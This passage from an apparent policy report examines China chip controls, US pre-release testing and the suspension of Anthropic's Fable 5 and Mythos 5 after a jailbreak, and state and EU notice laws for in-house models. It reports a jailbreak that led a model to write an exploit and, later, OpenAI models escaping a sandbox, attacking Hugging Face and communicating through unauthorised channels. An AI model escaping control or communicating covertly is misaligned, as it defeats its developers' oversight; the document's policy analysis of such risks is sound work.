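Whether the controls hold China back for long enough therefore depends on how soon automated research becomes decisive. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chipmakers would still be catching up. If it comes in the 2030s instead, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

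### What would have happened without the controls?

Estimating how much the controls have held China back requires a model of what would have happened if China could buy any chip it wanted. IFP's 2025 report provides a partial model. In its scenario, Nvidia sells China a Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance, and China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The US would then add between 3.3 and 4 times as much new compute as China in 2026, instead of about 11 times as much.

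At the growth rates used earlier, that difference equals about four to seven months of Chinese progress. This rough calculation covers only one year's chips and leaves out the equipment controls, whose effects have built up over several years. AI Frontiers argues that with better access to tools, the Chinese memory maker CXMT would have been closer to making advanced HBM, which is now Huawei's worst shortage. But the calculation also assumes that Chinese companies could afford the extra chips and that Beijing would let them buy them, and Beijing's response to the H200 makes the latter doubtful.

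Larger estimates of what tighter controls could do come mostly from supporters of those controls. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, describes a hypothetical scenario in which the United States closes the gaps in chip controls, stops distillation and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. IFP says the lead might exceed two years in the best case. These sources are not always independent of each other. Feith's testimony takes its chip figures from IFP and CFR, and Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's match CFR's.

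## What does the US government see before a model is released?

Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but they give officials no information about what American companies are building. Several states and the European Union have enacted notice requirements for frontier models. Congress has not, so federal officials have relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order and, in June 2026, pressure that two companies could not easily resist.

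### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Meta was not among them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

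Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A public model may refuse to write code for a cyberattack even though it can, and testers want to know what someone could get by bypassing the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. CAISI shares information with the developer, who may use it to improve the model. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

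CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A future administration could close it without asking Congress. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

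### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

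Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development would qualify, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. This early access is meant to let partners such as power grid operators and banks use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers can use the model.

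The 30 days therefore end when the model is released to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The original proposal was for 90 days, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty, and the order gives officials no power to delay or block its model.

Trump also included a clause under which nothing in that section of the order *authorises* a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Hayes and colleagues, who are lawyers, interpret the clause as barring the government from making the review mandatory, but the wording is narrower than that. A later section leaves intact any powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers on an AI model ten days later.

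### How Anthropic's models went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

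At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

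The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model found several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

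Anthropic thought this greatly exaggerated the danger. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most detailed public evidence on the question, though the company had an interest in the answer.

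Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

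By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. In return for the government ending the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for releasing these and future models. It also promised officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test it.

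Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing it back and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic's pre-release cooperation was voluntary in May, but by July the company had good reason to think it would lose a licence if it stopped cooperating.

### Is using a model an export?

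Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company, privately, that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without publishing a draft, inviting comments, or getting approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. It has often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm HSF Kramer says Nvidia received some in 2025. No company had previously received one for access to an AI model.

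Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this second rule to restrict every foreigner, so the ban also covered people with no link to those services, such as a Canadian programmer.

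A deeper objection is that a person who uses a model may not receive an export at all. The law treats a company giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". Handing over a model's weights would probably count. But someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

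In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software was not an export. BIS's November rule on renting chips is in doubt for the same reason, because it is unclear whether remote use of chips counts as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is meant to remove that doubt.

The government could argue that giving access to a model counts as exporting it, because a rival could distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. A programmer with enough time can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code.

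Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another argument, which is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This might justify barring foreigners from getting those answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. The distillation argument fits a ban on all access better, because even harmless answers are useful for distillation. But it would apply to every frontier model, and Lutnick restricted only two.

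Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard article calls it novel and uncertain. A court had a chance to decide when Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Legion could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic did not join the case.

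A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a court order. The government has not given up the claim. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how officials could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

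OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it called the arrangement a "short-term step" and made clear it did not want future releases to work this way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best products off the market with 90 minutes' warning, and OpenAI could reasonably expect the same if it refused.

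CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The government then lifted its restrictions, and OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. For two weeks, the voluntary review had worked like an approval requirement. The MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress, would write such a requirement into law.

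### The framework that nobody outside can read

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not describe it. On 4 August, officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but could not scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, so even they have been working partly from memory. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The day before, a coalition had asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

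The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a model is covered only if its weights are unpublished, it has state-of-the-art capabilities, and it poses a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from various parts of the administration share the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. It was still unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, and whether they could include foreign governments.

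Excluding open models is a strange choice for a system of pre-release checks. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open model once its weights are on thousands of computers, so its developer's only chance to find a serious problem is before publication. The best Chinese models are also mostly open, though Washington would have little influence over them anyway. The framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that", a source says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

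The framework also does not require companies to report incidents publicly. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) describes this as a gap that the Hugging Face breach in July exposed. A pre-release review would not have covered the research prototype involved in that breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

### Fast decisions and unpublished rules

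The main advantage of working without a statute is speed. Officials tested a repaired safeguard less than three weeks after hearing about a jailbreak, and they cleared GPT-5.6 in about two weeks. They can also change their tests whenever models acquire new abilities. A law that listed the dangerous abilities of 2024 might have left out many that worried officials in 2026.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. A detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it or to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't explain why the government hides the procedure. Publishing who conducts the review, what makes a model "state of the art" and how a company can object wouldn't help hackers.

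Without published criteria, companies can't tell whether officials treat them equally. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon at the time over its refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. These facts may suggest a political motive, but they don't prove one. Amazon's report was a real reason to look again at Fable 5, and OpenAI also had to delay a release.

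Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials also lack proportionate remedies. They had no procedure for asking a court or an expert panel to order a fix for one weakness, only a licence requirement that took the models away from hundreds of millions of people. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. June's events suggest otherwise for closed models, because everyone reaches them through servers the developer controls, but the argument is much stronger for open models.

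It is also doubtful whether the government has enough people and equipment for the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies have for the benchmark. CAISI has relied on OpenAI's experts to help it understand a model, and Anthropic has offered computing power for government tests. This help makes the tests quicker and probably better, but it also makes the testers depend on the companies they are testing, which matters most when a company does not want them to find something.

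The Congressional Research Service adds that the review could miss risks if large developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if 30 days is too short. Once the government holds sensitive details about many companies' models, its own systems also become an attractive target for thieves.

### Does anyone check whether a model can do AI research?

On the public evidence, the federal system does not test whether a model can speed up AI research. The classified benchmark in the executive order measures cyber capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as cybersecurity assessments. Tom's Hardware lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as CAISI's subjects, and NIST's announcement of the May agreements does not mention AI research. CAISI may have run such tests without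 announcing them, since its agreements are flexible and "national security risk" could cover a great deal. But officials have not publicly given the ability to speed up AI research as a reason for reviewing a model.

Eight days after Trump signed the order, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including "automated R&D that could accelerate these other risks", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A cyber test provides a little indirect information about a model's ability to do AI research, because a model that can find and exploit flaws in a large program is probably good at writing programs too, and AI research involves a lot of programming. But the test won't show whether the model can choose a worthwhile experiment or make sense of a surprising result.

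Timing is a bigger problem. The order lets companies consult the government about models still under development, but in August officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. These are best for checking the safeguards the public will encounter. By then, though, the company's researchers may have used the model for months. Officials also wouldn't learn from the model alone how much research the company has handed over to AI. METR needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate that.

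Two federal measures have affected the use of models inside companies, though neither appears to have been aimed at automated research. Lutnick's June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and two weeks later he exempted them for Mythos 5. Export-control law can therefore limit internal deployment, but only by nationality. Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem.

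The other measure is in the August framework, under which "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thinks this may mean that a company's own staff could not fully use the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework contains a short waiting period for research use. The waiting period would apply only to companies that volunteer, and perhaps only to the nearly finished version, so researchers might keep using an earlier one. It would also give a company that relies on its newest model for research a reason to submit it late or keep the review short.

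The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, could give officials a better view of models before release. The name is misleading, since the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

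An auditor inside a company could examine how it uses its models for research without waiting for a release. But the audit may not be very thorough if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Much will depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. To address automated research, the standards would need to cover models that a company uses only in-house, and officials would need to see the auditors' findings.

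## Which laws require notice, and do they cover models used only inside a company?

The European Union, California and China already require some AI developers to report to the authorities, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to give notice before using a new model to build the next one. The EU's duty applies earliest in a model's development because it depends on the size of the training run instead of the release date, but it is unclear whether it covers models used only inside a company. The American state laws cover internal use, but they rely on summaries that companies write about themselves, usually every three months.

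### Who must tell whom

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definitions and copy much of the rest.

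| Rule | Who tells whom | What triggers the duty | When | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer tells the European Commission | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, or the developer learns that it will | Within two weeks | Disputed |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Developer tells the EU's AI Office | Placing a model on the market; a serious incident | By the market date; 2 to 15 days for incidents | Yes for incidents, disputed for model reports |
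| California SB 53 | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Assessing risks from internal use (large developers); a critical safety incident | Every three months or on the developer's own schedule; 15 days for incidents | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus developing any frontier model (large developers) | Every three months or as agreed; 72 hours for incidents; a company statement before development | Yes, but the statement does not list models |
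| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Developer tells the state emergency agency, and the attorney general about incidents | As in New York | As in New York | As in New York |
| All three state laws | Developer tells the public | Releasing a new or substantially changed model | No later than the release | No |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Service provider tells the internet regulator | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Before launch, in practice | No |
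| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developer told the Commerce Department | Developing, or planning to develop, a model above 10^26 FLOP | On an ongoing basis | Yes |
| BIS proposal of 2024 (never final) | Developer would have told BIS | Planning such a training run within six months | Quarterly | Yes |

The state laws give little warning of a release, because they require a developer to publish its report only "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. The New York State Senate's bill text (2026) also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has a similar requirement.

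The maximum fines differ greatly. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The EU Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

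Chinese regulators usually test a model before they let a company launch it to the public, so China's rules work more like an approval requirement than a notice requirement. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore use a new model for its own research without filing anything.

### The American rule that began before training

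The United States once had a federal notice rule with an earlier trigger than any of today's state laws. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies developing large models, or planning to, had to report their training activities, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* identifies as the basis for the figure in Illinois's law. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

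In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule based on the order. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS whether they planned a training run above the threshold in the next six months, and then answer the agency's questions. BIS could have learned about a model before it was trained, whether or not the company planned to release it. Critics doubted that a law about industrial production allowed the government to demand this information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

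The Biden administration also told the Commerce Department, in a national security memorandum of October 2024, to test whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models" (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Today's federal testers have not said publicly that they check for this.

### One training run under these rules

Heron, the hypothetical model that finishes training in March and goes on sale in July, shows when each notice would arrive. Suppose its developer starts training on 1 January 2027 with 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Training passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 on day 29, and reaches about 3 × 10^26 after 90 days.

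The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, works in all three states, has signed the EU's Code and plans to sell Heron in Europe.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training starts | Company statements in New York and Illinois |
| 3 January | Heron passes 10^25 FLOP | EU notice, by 17 January at the latest |
| 29 January | Heron passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing |
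| 31 March | Training ends | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, to all three states |
| End of June | Researchers have used Heron for three months | The next summaries |
| July | Heron goes on sale | Public reports under the state laws, and a model report to the EU's AI Office |

The EU notice might be due before training starts. A developer that sets aside 100,000 chips for three months knows that it will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week deadline runs from when it knows. On 29 January, by contrast, Heron crosses the threshold that three states use to define a frontier model, and its developer has nothing to file.

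If the developer never planned to sell Heron, it would not have to file the July reports, and its lawyers could argue that it did not have to file the EU notice either.

### How much happens before release

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to Pistillo. More recent gaps may be shorter. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. But METR later estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, and at that pace two months would bring as much progress as four did before.

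Researchers may start using a model before its training finishes. Anthropic disclosed that it gave staff several early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and that a growing number of staff used the model over time. Heron could similarly be writing code for its successor by early March. Even a notice due at the end of training would arrive after this work had begun.

An earlier notice contains less information, though. On 17 January, Heron is two weeks into training, and even its developer doesn't know what it will be able to do. Officials learn from the EU notice that a large model is coming and can prepare questions, but they can't learn from it whether the model will speed up research. For that, they would need a second report once people in the company had started using the model.

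Companies can also argue that internal use is safer than release, because they can monitor the employees who use the model and switch it off. This is a good argument about misuse by strangers, but it is weaker for automated research because companies often give in-house models fewer safeguards and more access than public ones (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An in-house research model may be able to change experimental code or start training runs on the company's servers, which a public chatbot can't do.

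### Does the EU Act cover a model that stays in-house?

For a model like Heron, which the developer intends to sell in Europe, the EU's duties begin well before release. In a legal commentary first published in December 2025, Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act covers models that a company builds only for its own use, but argues that it could cover most of them.

The EU AI Act treats *systems* and *models* differently. It applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines this to include supplying the system "for own use". A company that gives staff in its Paris office an in-house research assistant therefore seems to be covered. But the duty to notify at 10^25 FLOP applies to models, and the Act covers models only when a company places them "on the market".

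Pistillo argues that a model used only inside a company can count as placed on the market under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the EU AI Act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can't do much research without access to code, chips and other tools, and connecting it to them makes it part of a system. The European Commission's guidelines offer some support, since they list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

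However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that this describes a model that helps build its successor. Pistillo would answer that the exemption ends when the model goes into service in-house, but this assumes that in-house service counts as placing the model on the market, which is the point in dispute. A recital can help a court interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court that gave "on the market" its ordinary meaning could reject the whole argument.

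Recital 97 supports both sides. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Work on the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. Under the recital, models with systemic risk, the group the 10^25 threshold applies to, should also always be subject to the relevant obligations.

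Models and systems that a company builds and uses only for "scientific research and development" are also exempt. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because another recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, and counts work as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, a small model trained to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one used to improve a company's training methods would not.

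The comparison with chemicals has limits. Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as at CERN's particle collider, and that EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including privately funded work. A company that built a model only to do AI research would have a reasonable case for the exemption, even though officials would most want to know about that kind of model.

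The Act could apply even when the model, the computers and the staff are all in California, if people in the EU use the model's output. A company might avoid this by not sharing the research results with its European offices.

Kwon and Casper are more confident that the Act would cover most in-house models, but they rely on Pistillo's analysis, so their view is not independent support. They also say that for an internal-only model, officials would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because detailed model reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their view on coverage, because if connecting a model to in-house tools places it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

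The answer matters because the Code requires model reports to cover automated research. A signatory must describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. No American state law requires this much detail. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

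### What the states ask about internal use

The three state laws plainly cover internal use, but they require very little of companies. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks.

The laws set no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this gives companies a reason to do fewer or less careful assessments. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safety measures before it uses a model "extensively" in-house. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York defines "extensively".

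The summaries might not mention automated research. These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could double the speed of its research with a new model, conclude in good faith that this created no such risk, and send the state a summary that left out the speedup.

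A summary can also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may have very different abilities. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it may judge each one too small. In California, it can also choose any reasonable reporting schedule longer than three months. New York's office must agree to any such change.

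The states have few ways to check what they receive. The summaries don't include the underlying test results, and California's law has no procedure for verifying the summaries. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor will see unredacted documents and review the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee.

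California's law lets officials share incident reports with the federal government, but it doesn't mention sharing the internal-use summaries. New York's office is allowed to share both. California's summaries go to an emergency services agency, which has little reason to employ experts in AI research, and the federal testers who do have such experts might never see them.

Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, have to send the summaries. A well-funded start-up that used a frontier model for research and sold nothing would not have to send any, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

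Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a detailed account of how a company automates research could help competitors if it leaked. Frequent filings would also take up researchers' time. Kwon and Casper answer that other regulators handle similar secrets. Nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins. But those regulators have had decades to hire specialists, and the state offices have not.

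### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but probably no state law required it to tell the authorities.

Only California's law was in force at the time. All three states define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories, and Arnold and Llerena apply the definition to the breach. Three of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so they don't apply. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

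Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's models may have met the first of these conditions, though it was unclear in July whether the models had tried to hide their actions. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, which makes deception somewhat easier to argue. The second condition is probably met too, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive it. The last condition is the most doubtful. The models evaded their developer's control, but the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

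KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states more firmly that no report was due. But it describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the fourth category, so Arnold and Llerena's "arguably" fits the law's text better.

California's legislature narrowed the law on purpose. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one amendment limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another kept risk assessments of internal models out of public reports. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign and that the work was not finished.

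Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. On California's form, companies give the date, a short description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. The public learned much more from what OpenAI and Hugging Face published voluntarily.

The EU's Code would have been more likely to require a report. Kwon and Casper note that its incident rules cover serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. A signatory has five days to send a first report of such a breach.

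In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. Monitoring would help a company notice a breach, but officials would hear about it only if the state also widened its definition of an incident.

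Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if no one is hurt. Such a rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. But incident reports are a poor way to track automated research, because a model can make research much faster without anything going wrong.

### Why training compute is a poor guide to research ability

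Outside China, whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on the compute used to train it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, but a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as algorithms improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a model as good as one that took 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029, far below the state threshold and barely above the EU's. In 2030, it would fall below both.

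A distilled model can also stay below a compute threshold, because most of the compute went into training the larger model it learned from. The EU Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, so it includes some of the compute behind a distilled model. The state laws count the original training run and later modifications, but don't mention compute used to produce the data.

A company can also get more research out of a model after training by running more copies, giving them better tools or letting each one work on a problem for longer. If Heron's developer used the same 100,000 chips to run Heron as a researcher for the next 90 days, at the same 40% of their speed, the chips would perform another 3 × 10^26 FLOP. None of this computation would count towards a training threshold unless it went into training a model. The company could double the number of copies without triggering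 any new notice.

A compute threshold can also cover too many models. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP to generate video might be useless for AI research. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and most were no longer at the frontier a year later. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The next year he signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

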